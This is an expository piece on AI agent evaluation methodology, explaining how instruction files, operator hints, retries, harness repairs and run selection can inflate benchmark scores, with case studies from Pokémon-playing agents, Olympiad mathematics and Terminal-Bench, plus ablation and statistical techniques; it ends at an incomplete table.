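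In the October 2026 experiment by Tao and colleagues, an optimising agent studied the traces and scores of earlier attempts, then tried up to four revisions of each skill. The optimised skills reached 60.7%, against 56.4% for human-written ones, but did worse in natural science, cybersecurity and finance. The result shows that a program can now write better instructions than people on average, so confirming that no person wrote a file is no longer enough to rule out expert help in it.

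General instruction files seem to add much less. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories. Files written by the repositories' developers raised success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files written by models lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance. Both kinds made the agents do more work and raised costs by about a fifth.

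*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared no file, a file that was always in the prompt, and pages that the agent could look up. Over 288 runs, Claude Code passed 53.3% with no file and 55.6% with the file always loaded, while Codex passed 58.8% with no file and 56.9% with it always loaded. The experiment used only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points, so it is weak evidence that such files do nothing.

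A likely reason for the contrast with skills is that an agent can often learn about a repository by reading it, but cannot so easily work out a specialist procedure. So if a general project guide raises a benchmark score by ten points, the evaluator has good reason to check what the file contains.

### Rules for files

1. Start each run with an empty memory or with a frozen one that you publish. Before the agent starts, compare its working folder with the benchmark's official version and account for every extra file. Clear the memory between tasks as well, unless the claim is about learning from one task to the next. In that case, fix the order of the tasks and publish it.

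2. Log every write to a stored file, with the time, the author and the source of the information. "Written by the agent" is not enough, because an agent can copy a solution from a website or from another run. Save the full prompt too, so that text loaded at the start does not disappear from the record.

3. Keep grades, expected answers and failure reports from test runs where neither the agent nor any program that writes its files can read them. Other people's published traces may contain the same information. Khatri cut off internet access and deleted the later history of each repository, so that the agent could not look up the real fix. If a task needs the internet, log what the agent downloads.

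4. Search the files for task names, run identifiers and expected outputs before the scored run. Then have someone read them, because a search will miss an answer in different words. Check any scripts that come with a skill, since a script can solve the task even if the instructions beside it look harmless.

5. Rerun the evaluation with the files blanked and everything else unchanged. Remove the text from the prompt as well as from the folder, as Khatri did. Include the tasks whose traces mention the file, and choose others that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because a task that it always passes or always fails may hide a difference. A fall in the score shows that the file helped. The log of who wrote it, and from what, is still necessary to decide whether that help was compatible with the claim.

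### When a coding agent has seen the results

Suppose a developer runs an agent on a benchmark, gives the failed traces and their grades to a second coding agent, and asks it to write an AGENTS.md file for the next attempt. No person writes any advice, and perhaps nobody reads the file. The failure report in ForgeCode's language-ranking file looks like it was produced this way, though nothing public confirms it.

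The developer gave the second agent the test results, which contained information about the test that was not in the task description. That information reaches the scored run just as it would if a person had studied the failures. Those tasks therefore belong to the building set, even though the developer might argue that no human strategy entered the run.

How much harm the file does depends on what it contains. If it gives the expected answer, the agent has nothing left to work out. Advice to inspect the data before choosing a method might help even on tasks that nobody has seen. Details about the grader, such as an output format missing from the task description, fall between these two and can raise scores a lot. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points. A file that steered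 the agent around those defects might bring a similar gain without making the agent any better at the work.

Independent review of the file helps only if the reviewer checks whether it leaks the answer. In Tao and colleagues' system, a reviewer rejects a revised skill if it makes no substantive change, if agents never load it, or if it is unusable. None of these criteria covers a skill that gives away the answer. Their 60.7% result is good evidence that graded practice can produce better instructions, but it does not measure how an agent would perform on its first encounter with a task.

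If an evaluator wants to claim that a system can learn from its failures, the process that writes the file is part of the system under test, and removing the file would remove that ability. The evaluator should still freeze the finished file and test the system with it on new tasks.

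## Controlling hints, retries and repairs during the run

An evaluator who has written the claim and checked every file can still spoil the result by helping the agent during the run, sometimes without noticing. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited him in the early 1900s. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was away.

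The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. As he reported in his 1907 book about the horse, Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew it and nearly always wrong when the questioner did not. Hans also did badly when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people were unknowingly bending forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and raising their heads a little when the count reached the right number, which stopped it.

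If an operator types "look again" only after mistakes, the agent can infer whether its answer was right from whether a message arrives, much as Clever Hans knew when to stop tapping from his questioner's head movements. This can happen even when the operator is honest, as Hans's owner, von Osten, seems to have been. Pfungst's test worked because the questioner didn't know the answer and so couldn't reveal it. An evaluator can do the same by keeping the score and the solution from anyone who can communicate with the agent.

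### The first Pokémon run

The Gemini project described earlier shows how much help can build up when nobody separates the helper from the results. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) calls the first playthrough a development run. Joel Zhang, the independent developer, began streaming it on 28 March 2025 and changed the harness whenever Gemini struggled. Gemini finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours.

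One major aid was a map that the harness built from the game's memory, recording the type of each tile Gemini had explored and the number of visits. On his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang argues that human players build mental maps as they go and that models could not yet do so. With this map, as with the text map in the minimalist harness, a run can still support a claim about Gemini's planning but not about its ability to see. When Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game, Gemini played about as well using only the text.

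Zhang also added a path-finding helper in mid-April, while Gemini was stuck in a maze in the Team Rocket hideout. The helper was another copy of Gemini, instructed to simulate a route-finding method in its reasoning and check the result against the map. It sometimes found routes of 150 actions, and no conventional program calculated them. Gemini had written most of the prompts for both this helper and the boulder one. Zhang's contribution was to notice that Gemini needed a separate planner.

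The boulder helper came later, after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road by itself and slowed down on the others. The helper's prompt explained how boulders move and how to set out a solution, but did not include any solutions. In the second run, the helper also solved boulder puzzles in the Seafoam Islands, a dungeon Gemini had never entered in the first run, so it was clearly doing more than repeating stored answers to Victory Road.

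Zhang says the Lift Key hint was the only specific one he gave, but viewers noticed another in the Team Rocket hideout, where he told Gemini to stay on one floor and solve its maze. The instruction probably did little good, since Gemini left the floor anyway, but Zhang's omission of it shows why an evaluator should not rely on memory. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, Zhang also limited Gemini's use of escape items, which take the player out of a dungeon. Such a limit corrects a bad strategy even though it mentions no particular place.

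Zhang also argued in his defence that Claude Plays Pokémon, a similar project by an Anthropic employee, went through comparable refinements before its stream began. This is a fair point, because a repair made in private before a run can supply as much strategy as one made live. It gives both projects a reason to disclose their repairs, but doesn't make either result unaided. Claude's harness kept changing after the stream began. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an account of Claude's eventual win, mentions frequent changes and treats the game as too long and expensive for a rigorous benchmark.

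### What the second run can prove

Zhang adopted much stricter rules for the second run. He would step in only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, and he was prepared to wait weeks before deciding that it had. If a repair was necessary, he would make it and restart the game. He restarted once, five days in, so that Gemini could play alongside a new version of Claude. The restart could have hidden a bad start, but Zhang gave the reason publicly.

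The new attempt began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours, almost exactly half as long as the first. It is tempting to treat the difference as a measure of what the interventions were worth, or as proof that Gemini had never needed them. It can't support either conclusion, because too much else had changed:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro was a newer version.
- The finished harness was available from the start, including both helpers.
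- A new prompt told Gemini to play as if it had never seen the game. Gemini had previously spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in the remakes, and the prompt seems to have reduced such mistakes. Google's researchers thought it might also have suppressed useful knowledge.
- Gemini took a different route, which included the difficult and optional Seafoam Islands.

There was also only one run of each kind, and luck matters in a game this long. The second run is good evidence that this model and harness could finish Pokémon Blue without live help, but the harness still contained what Zhang had learned from watching 813 hours of the same game.

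### When a program makes the repairs

*Continual Harness*, a later paper by Karten, Zhang and colleagues, replaces the human editor with a program called the Refiner. At regular intervals, the Refiner reads a recent stretch of play and looks for problems such as walking in circles, failed tool calls and stalled goals. It then rewrites the prompt and revises the helpers, skills and memory while the game continues. The same model plays the game and acts as the Refiner.

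The researchers compared this system with a minimal harness and one that experts had built by hand, counting the button presses needed to reach each milestone. In both Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, the self-editing system closed most of the gap between the two. Its route-finding skills also improved. At first its paths were nearly 50% longer than the best possible ones, but the excess soon fell below 10%. It still lagged behind the expert harness in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in long battles.

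The Refiner had no access to the scoring milestones or the game's underlying code. This is a form of blinding, since the Refiner could not steer the agent towards a milestone it had not been given. The result therefore supports a claim that the whole system can improve its own play. However, people chose which failures the Refiner should look for, after seeing many of them in the earlier Pokémon runs.

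In some versions of the experiment, the researchers chose a successful earlier run and started from its saved harness. This is a sensible way to test whether lessons carry over, but these versions did not start from nothing, and any account of their efficiency should include the resources used to find the successful run.

An automatic helper can also do much of the reasoning. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Jev, a system that picks from a list of choices, had finished the game in under a week. Claude Opus 5 had coached it through dead ends. Mathiesen jokes on the project's web page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". As with NVIDIA's supervisor, the result is the joint work of Jev and its coach.

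### Finishing a game from screenshots

By June 2026 a model could do without most of these aids. Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". According to its video caption, the model used raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. This is much stronger evidence than Gemini's 2025 result that a model can play from the screen. But Anthropic did not publish the harness, the cost or the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether anyone intervened.

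A hobbyist, qingze, tried to reproduce the result with a harness of about 800 lines of code and described the run in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. At each turn, Fable 5 received only its instructions, a periodically summarised history, a screenshot and its own notes. It could press buttons and rewrite the notes. It won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns in a single uninterrupted session, which cost $65.40. That makes Anthropic's claim more plausible, but qingze stopped the run at 2,000 turns, long before the end of the game.

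Even this harness contained lessons from earlier failures. In one early run, a small model wrote in its notes that all movement was impossible, and acted as if this were true for more than 1,800 turns. The hobbyist then added an instruction to treat old notes as guesses, which is general advice that would help in almost any long task.

The hobbyist also found that Fable 5 had retained information about the game from training. It correctly predicted which Pokémon its rival would choose, although the prompt told it to trust only the screen and its notes. Controls on the operator would not remove this training contamination. The run can show that Fable 5 can read the screen and act on it without live help, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would explore a game that was not in its training data.

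### "Let us try to solve the problem by induction"

In mathematics, a one-sentence hint can help as much as one of Zhang's helpers. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Their pipeline had Gemini write, criticise and revise solutions. For Problem 1 they added "Let us try to solve the problem by induction", and for Problem 2 they suggested analytic geometry, which turns geometry problems into algebra.

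The researchers disclosed both hints and acknowledged that the hints helped. They argued that the hints mainly saved computation, because the methods were so general that a larger system would have assigned an agent to try each one anyway. On this view, the title was justified because Gemini already had the necessary reasoning ability.

This has some merit, but a search can take many attempts. Suppose a model tries induction in one attempt out of ten, solves the problem in half of those attempts, and never solves it any other way. A hint to use induction raises its chance of success per attempt from 5% to 50%. Without the hint, it would need 14 attempts to have at least an even chance of producing a correct proof, and something would then have to pick out that proof from the failures. The hint replaces both the extra attempts and the judgement about which method to pursue.

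The hints also mattered for the medal. Each problem is worth seven points, so the three problems solved without hints were worth 21, and a gold medal that year required 35. The first version of the paper showed that Gemini could reach gold with two suggestions from people who knew which methods suited the problems, but the paper's title claimed more than that.

In a revised version of their paper, Huang and Yang removed the two hint sentences, changed nothing else, and still obtained correct solutions to both problems, though with more computation. They then also used Grok-4 and GPT-5 to solve the same five problems without hints. This is strong evidence that the hints were unnecessary. The paper does not give success rates with and without the hints, so we cannot tell how much they had raised the chance of success.

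Google's instructions to its model for the 2025 Olympiad also included general hints and tips on approaching Olympiad problems, according to its announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The model also had access to a selected collection of good solutions to other problems. Advice that is the same for all six problems is a milder form of help than a suggestion about one problem, because the model must still work out which method suits which problem. Readers would need to see the wording to know how mild it was.

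In Mastodon posts in July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao imagined an Olympiad in which students had days instead of hours, used calculators or the internet, or worked together. Their team leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form or steer them away from unpromising approaches. The leader might submit only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Tao thought that students who would not win even a bronze medal under the normal rules might reach gold under some of these conditions. He therefore warned against comparing AI results with each other, or with human results, unless the conditions were the same.

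### How an empty message carries information

Some of Tao's changes give the contestants no mathematics at all, yet they could raise a score considerably. "Try again" is the simplest case. Suppose a solver gets half of its answers right, and each attempt is independent. If the operator asks for another attempt at every question and counts only the last answer, the expected score stays at 50%. If the operator asks only when the answer is wrong, the solver keeps its correct half and gets half of the remainder on the second attempt:

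0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

The extra 25 points come from the operator knowing which answers to leave alone. The solver has not improved, and the message contains no advice.

The effect grows on long tasks. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time and cannot recover from an error finishes 10.7% of its runs. If someone says "look again" after each wrong step and allows one more try, the success rate per step rises to 96%, and the agent finishes 66.5% of its runs. A reader of the transcript would see only an agent correcting its own mistakes after occasional reminders.

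Some published experiments made this mistake by using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising its own, and the models seemed to improve. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) reports that without this information, the models tested did not improve and often did worse, because they changed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

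That paper's title is now out of date. Huang and Yang's pipeline uses the model's own criticism, without an answer key, and accepts a proof only after it passes five checks. MathArena, an independent project that tests models on mathematics, ran the published code on a 2025 university competition held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline. Models can therefore gain a lot from checking their work, but an evaluator can credit them with that ability only if they also decide when to check and when to stop.

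Choosing which runs to publish can mislead readers even if nobody sends the solver a message. If a solver succeeds 10% of the time, someone who makes 16 independent attempts and publishes the best one will have a success to show 81.5% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A report can legitimately say that a system solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts, and that may be the most useful figure for a best-help claim. But presenting the chosen run as typical makes the solver look about eight times as reliable as it is.

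Discarding runs has a similar effect. Imagine that an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and the operator searches the logs of the 60 failures for technical faults. A long log nearly always contains something that could count as one. If the operator discards 30 of the failed runs without checking the successes in the same way, the pass rate rises from 40% to 57% (40 of 70).

### A disputed idea

A hint may also pass between research groups long before anyone writes a prompt. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours to find it. A computer has checked the proof, so the dispute that followed was about where the method came from.

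Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who works on these equations, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science reported both positions in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

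No public evidence settles who is right. Hearing that a capable rival is making progress with a certain method helps even someone who has not seen the work, so denying having seen it does not fully answer Buckmaster's complaint. But specialists often reach similar ideas independently, and the order of events alone cannot prove that one group borrowed from another.

The most useful evidence would be the dated instructions to the agents and the logs showing when the method first appeared. If the instructions named the method, a person supplied the direction, wherever that person got it. If the agents tried many approaches and reached this one without being steered, OpenAI would have a much stronger claim that the agents found it themselves. Schemes for grading autonomy in mathematics depend on this kind of record. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents may still have done most of the work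 of turning the idea into a proof, but the claim that they also chose the approach would be weaker.

### Running the evaluation without helping

1. **Write the messages in advance and send them on a schedule.** If the agent is to receive "check your work", send it after every answer or every hundred steps, whether or not the work is correct. The timing then reveals nothing about the answer. The message may still help by prompting a check that the agent would not have made, so treat it as part of the harness and include it in the claim. Do not let the operator reword it during the run.

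2. **Keep the score and the solution from the operator.** The person who looks after the machines needs to know whether the program is running and has enough memory and money, but seldom needs to see how well the agent is doing. Have someone else grade the work, preferably after all the runs have finished. If the operator has to answer the agent's questions, choose someone who does not know the solution, and give them a fixed list of facts that they may reveal. Apply the same restrictions to any automatic supervisor.

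3. **Set the stopping rules beforehand.** Alongside the budget and retry rules, fix a time limit and the conditions for giving up. Zhang's willingness to wait weeks before declaring Gemini stuck was a good principle, but a definite limit would have left less to his judgement. Decide in advance which faults make a run invalid, and apply the test to successes as well as failures. Then report every run that started, including abandoned ones, and say whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts.

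4. **Restart after any repair.** If someone changes a prompt, tool, file or rule, end the run and begin again with an empty memory. Repeat the other tasks too if the change could affect them. Those who cannot afford to repeat a 400-hour run can let it continue, but should label everything after the repair as assisted. A restart does not make a task unseen again, so a first-contact claim will still need a new one.

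An evaluator can make an exception for a crash unrelated to the agent's choices, provided that the evaluator wrote the exception down beforehand and restores the exact state from before the crash. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports six server restarts during a run of just over 27 hours, marks them on a timeline, and includes the 20 minutes they took in the total. Restarting a server gives the agents no strategy if the world comes back unchanged, but it would help them a lot if the operator could choose to restart just after a character died.

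Some work needs people to step in, especially in a laboratory where a mistake could damage equipment. In such cases, the evaluator can show exactly when they did. *PACE-SIMS* (2026), a study of an agent that operates an instrument for analysing materials, includes a 37-page transcript that contains every human prompt and marks each intervention during the run with a coloured flag.

An evaluator who suspects that operators are still giving the agent hints can repeat Pfungst's experiment. The evaluator chooses half of the tasks at random, gives the operators the answers only to those tasks, and keeps everything else the same. If the agent does clearly better on that half, the operators are helping it, even if nobody can find the hint in the transcript.

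## Measuring how much of the score the human help supplied

Pfungst's comparison works for any aid, not only for hints from an operator. Run the evaluation with the aid and without it, keep the model, tasks and budget the same, and subtract:

effect of the aid = mean score with it − mean score without it

By this measure, the human-written skill files that Li and colleagues tested were worth 16.6 points, about a third of the final score.

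Keeping everything else the same is difficult. For example, the tasks must come from the same version of the benchmark. When the company Z.ai repaired only the computer environments in Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9%, according to Buchanan and colleagues. An evaluator who had added a memory file at the same time might have attributed those 5.5 points to the file. Deleting a file also shortens the prompt, which can itself change a model's behaviour, so a condition with irrelevant text of the same length is worth adding.

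The average can also hide losses. If an aid helps the agent solve fifteen more tasks but makes it fail ten it would have solved alone, the average effect is the same as if the aid had added five and lost none. An evaluation should therefore report the tasks gained and lost as well as the difference.

### Aids that depend on each other

An ablation is a repeat of the evaluation with one aid removed and everything else unchanged. If a harness contains several aids, removing them one at a time can give the wrong answer. These invented scores show two ways it can happen:

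| Aids present | A route planner that needs a map | The same answer in two files |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| First only | 20% | 60% |
| Second only | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

Removing either the planner or the map lowers the score by 40 points. These two drops add up to 80, although the planner and map together raised the score by only 40. With the duplicated answer, removing either file leaves the score unchanged, so someone who blanked the files one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

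The two settings OpenAI switched on for ARC-AGI-3 may work like the planner and the map. Keeping the model's reasoning makes its history longer, which could make summaries of that history more valuable. Testing this would require running the model with neither setting, with each alone, and with both.

Each added aid doubles the number of combinations to test, so five aids need 32 conditions, not counting repeat runs. Evaluators could test fewer conditions by removing all the human aids at once and, if the score falls, restoring them singly and in pairs. This would detect an answer that more than one aid supplies, which removing one aid at a time would miss.

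*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* used a different shortcut, adding requirements in a fixed order. The simplest agent described each game's rules in text. The second also had to write them as a working program, the third was also prompted to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to check it against recorded play. With GPT-5.5, requiring a program lowered the score at both reasoning settings. The simplification prompts helped in three of the four combinations of model and setting, and the agent with checking scored highest in all four. But the study didn't test checking without the simplification prompts, so it cannot show whether checking would have worked as well without them.

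### Crossing harnesses with models

The effect of an aid can also depend on the model. A crossed design runs every harness with every model, so the evaluator can see whether a harness helps all the models or only one, and whether the same model leads in each harness.

The PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition, shows why this matters. In its speedrunning contest, agents raced through Pokémon Emerald as far as the first gym. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, describe each system along five dimensions:

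- **State:** the information the agent receives, from raw images to data read out of the game's memory.
- **Tools:** what it can use besides the buttons, such as a route-finder.
- **Memory:** what it can store outside the model's immediate context.
- **Feedback:** how it learns that something has gone wrong. The instructions for the PokéAgent Challenge include human help during the run here.
- **Fine-tuning:** any extra training on Pokémon.

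The well-known projects in which Claude, GPT and Gemini played Pokémon differed in state, tools and memory all at once. They also counted progress in "steps", "actions" or "turns" without a shared definition. Their results are therefore very weak evidence of which model played better.

Karten and colleagues ran five models in one harness to separate the model's effect from the harness's. Gemini 3 Flash finished the route in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The comparison is fair for this harness, but another harness might change the order. The researchers also tried general coding harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, which lost track of their progress over thousands of steps. A fully crossed design would have run all five models in each of those harnesses too.

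The choice of score also affects the ranking. The game kept running while the agents thought, so ranking by time penalised slow models. The team Deepest needed 649 steps, the fewest of any team that finished, but ranked fifth by time. The winner used 1,608 steps and took just over 40 minutes.

The five dimensions also have no obvious place for written advice. Deepest's entry, for example, included a "Guidebook" with an instruction to choose Mudkip as the first Pokémon because Mudkip has an advantage over the first gym leader. An evaluator could count this as state or memory, but anyone looking for strategy leakage should put instructions in a separate category.

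Effects measured on one model can go out of date quickly. The competition's organisers found that models without a harness completed effectively 0% of the route. The later Continual Harness experiments compared a richer harness with a minimalist one that included a text map, rather than with no harness. The richer harness barely raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate and made the weaker Flash-Lite model perform worse, so even the direction of the effect depended on the model.

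Entrants to a public leaderboard choose which combinations of model and harness to submit, so it may not test every model with every harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-5 scored from 33.9% to 49.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GPT-5.3-Codex from 64.7% to 78.4%. The harnesses that produced the lowest and highest scores differed between the two models, so the similar spreads do not show that any particular harness helped both equally.

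### Whether the help works on new tasks

A large effect is more impressive if it also appears on tasks that the harness's builders had not seen. The transfer ratio expresses this as a number:

transfer ratio = effect on held-out tasks ÷ effect on tasks the authors had seen

A ratio near 1 suggests that the aid is general, like a better way of storing notes, while a ratio near 0 suggests that it is specific to the seen tasks. The harness that replays a person's moves would have a ratio of 0, because moves recorded in one game are useless in another. But the ratio can also be low because the held-out tasks are too hard for any aid to help. If the effect on the seen tasks is small, the ratio is unstable and not worth reporting.

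The ratio depends heavily on sorting the tasks correctly. In the published figures, the Duke harness added 97.1 points on TR87 and nothing on BP35. If TR87 had been a seen game, as the foundation's argument implied, the ratio would be 0 ÷ 97.1, or 0.

But both games were new to the researchers, so the average effect on held-out games is 48.6 points. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the harness solved the three games the researchers built it on in about as many actions as people needed. If its effect on those three games was close to 100 points, the ratio of the held-out effect to that effect is about 0.49.

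For a broader comparison, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent from the same Duke researchers with a self-reported 50.2% on the public games. If that score covers all 25 games, the agent scored 100% on the three building games, and the model alone would have scored about zero, then the agent averaged 43.4% on the other 22 games, for a ratio of about 0.43. This is a rough estimate, since the entry predates the benchmark's launch and may cover fewer games. Still, a ratio near the middle is more plausible than 0.

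Two games are too few to settle the question. If a harness solves half of all new games and fails completely on the rest, two random games will produce one success and one failure 50% of the time. If it solves a fifth or four fifths of them, the same split still appears 32% of the time. The foundation also chose these two games to illustrate an extreme contrast, so they were not a random sample.

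Even with many tasks, a single ratio can hide how results change with difficulty. *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton thesis, compared five harness configurations using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Starting with a harness from an earlier run sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but harnesses that could not change during play did worse as the game became harder. Reporting transfer separately for easy and hard tasks would be more informative.

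### Separating strategy from extra time

A harness can raise a score by supplying better ideas or by letting the model do more work within the time limit. Buchanan and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by running OpenAI's models in the company's own harness, Codex, and in Terminus 2. Under the normal time limits, switching from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered scores by up to 29.9 points. They then gave the models up to 32 times as long.

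The extra time closed most of a gap of about 20 points with GPT 5.4 and cut a gap of about 30 points to 5 with GPT 5.4 mini. In an earlier abstract, Buchanan and colleagues wrote that a larger budget "closes the gap", which is slightly too strong for the smaller model. But most of Codex's advantage came from working faster. More than half of all failed runs in the study had run out of time.

Codex may still have contained useful human strategy, because good advice also saves time. In the earlier induction example, 14 attempts could replace the hint, even though the hint was pure strategy. Extra time can therefore show that an agent can manage without an aid, but not that the aid contained no strategy. Checking for strategy still requires reading the prompts and ablating them.

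The most useful result is often an exchange rate between help and budget, such as "the hint was worth 14 attempts". To calculate it, the evaluator has to measure the score at several budgets, with and without the help. The evaluator also has to decide which resource to hold equal, since two harnesses that take the same time may use very different amounts of money or text.

At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.9 points higher with the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. Higher spending cannot explain the gain, because ARC Prize reports that the model cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 in the Standard harness.

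Unequal limits don't always favour the winner either. Karten and colleagues ran the same Gemini model in Continual Harness and in a rival called Hermes on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Continual Harness scored 20.54% and Hermes 8.25%, although Hermes had a looser limit on actions and cost seven times as much. Hermes would have won if the score had counted finished levels instead of efficiency, since it finished 70 against 64. It scored lower because it used about 15 times as many actions as people on the levels it finished, while Continual Harness used about 1.5 times as many.

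### Benchmarks with a guided mode

Some benchmarks can be run both with and without human guidance. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, can give the agent only the final goal or a series of smaller questions that lead to it. In the original 2024 results, guidance raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.5% to 17.5% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 17.5% to 15.0%. On 40 tasks, those changes are two extra successes and one extra failure, which is weak evidence that guidance helped or harmed either model. Newer models solve nearly all of the challenges without guidance, so it can add little to their scores.

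TextQuests, a 2025 benchmark of 25 classic text-adventure games, also tests agents with the games' official hint booklets. An agent with the booklets must still find the relevant hint and act on it over hundreds of moves, but it doesn't have to solve every puzzle itself. Its score with them therefore shows how well it can follow help, and its score without them is better evidence of exploration and puzzle-solving.

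People can also add guidance to a benchmark by accident. Buchanan and colleagues describe 11 Terminal-Bench tasks whose instructions didn't match their tests. Z.ai fixed these tasks by adding the tests' requirements to the instructions. In their own revision, Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the test requires can reveal part of the answer.

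### Counting bits and measuring programs

Another approach is to measure the help itself, using information theory, by counting the messages the helper could have sent. Choosing among *k* messages conveys at most log₂ *k* bits. Choosing one of eight hints therefore conveys at most three bits, and deciding whether to send "look again" or stay silent conveys at most one.

The number of possible messages, *k*, does limit how much a message can raise the success rate. Without a helper, the agent could choose one of the *k* messages at random and act on it. It would choose the helper's message with probability 1/*k*, so its chance of success would be at least 1/*k* of its chance with help. A message can therefore multiply the success rate of an agent that guesses this way by at most *k*. If there are ten possible methods, the induction hint conveys about 3.3 bits and reaches this limit by raising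 the success rate tenfold.

But the number of bits in the help doesn't measure how much it improves an agent's chance of success. A single bit might raise one agent's chance from 50% to 100% and another's from 0.001% to 0.002%. Real agents also don't choose at random. One that always tries to prove a conjecture will never look for a counterexample, so learning that the conjecture is false, which is one bit, could take it from no chance of success to a good one. A long manual may contain thousands of bits and not improve an agent's chance at all.

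The bit count is more useful for limiting how much information an operator can send. A menu of four permitted messages allows two bits per message, so a hundred messages can carry 200 bits, enough for a 25-character password at eight bits per character.

Description length measures a solution by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The ARC Prize Foundation used a practical version of this measure to check that its games differed from one another. It considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined.

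That rule is lenient. Suppose two games each need a 200-line program. The pair fails only if a single program of 200 lines or fewer solves both. If the shortest program that solves both has 210 lines, the pair passes, even though the second game added only ten lines. Games that satisfy the rule can therefore have a lot in common, so a builder's advice about one has a good chance of carrying over to another.

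An evaluator could apply the same idea to an aid. If a solution takes 200 lines and the agent has to write only 20 of them after reading a skill file, the file supplied 90% of the solution's length. This would be a good way to detect copied scripts but a poor measure of difficulty. One line that gets past a security filter may take days to find, while 180 lines of routine set-up may take a model a few seconds. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so the percentage depends on how concisely somebody wrote the code.

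### Whether a ten-point drop could be luck

Measuring the effect on the score avoids these problems, but the score varies by chance. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks five times each, with and without the contents of a memory file, for 445 runs in each condition. The agent passes 267 runs (60.0%) with the file and 222 (49.9%) with the file blanked, a drop of 10.1 points.

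If every run were independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, would be:

√(0.600 × 0.400 / 445 + 0.499 × 0.501 / 445) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, here from 3.6 to 16.6 points. The drop looks real.

But an agent that can do a task once can often do it again, so five runs of one task are not independent evidence about the file. To account for this, the evaluator clusters by task, calculating the drop for each task and dividing the standard deviation of those 89 drops by √89.

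Suppose that blanking the file takes 20 tasks from five passes to none and 11 from none to five, and leaves the other 58 unchanged. The total is still 45 fewer passes, but the standard deviation is now 58.5 points and the standard error 6.2, so the interval runs from about −2 to 22 points. Because the interval includes zero, the file might make no difference on tasks of this kind in general.

Clustering does not always widen the interval. If nine tasks had gone from five passes to none and the other 80 had stayed the same, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the interval would run from about 4 to 16 points. The evaluator has to check the individual tasks to know which case applies.

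The right calculation also depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only these 89 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and such consistent changes are strong evidence that the file mattered. If it concerns command-line work in general, the evaluator needs the clustered interval, and would have to add new tasks, not just more runs of the same ones, to narrow it much. Running each task fifty times would shrink the first calculation's margin from 6.5 points to about 2, but the clustered margin would stay at about 12 if the same 31 tasks kept changing in the same way.

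## Recording the help, disclosing it and auditing for what was left out

Evaluators can remove and measure only the aids they know about. Outsiders know about fewer, and often have only a score and a description written by people who want the score to look good. To check that description, they need records of the run and someone with time to read them, since a single entry on Terminal-Bench can produce 445 transcripts.

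### What a run should leave behind

| Record | What an outsider can learn from it |
|---|---|
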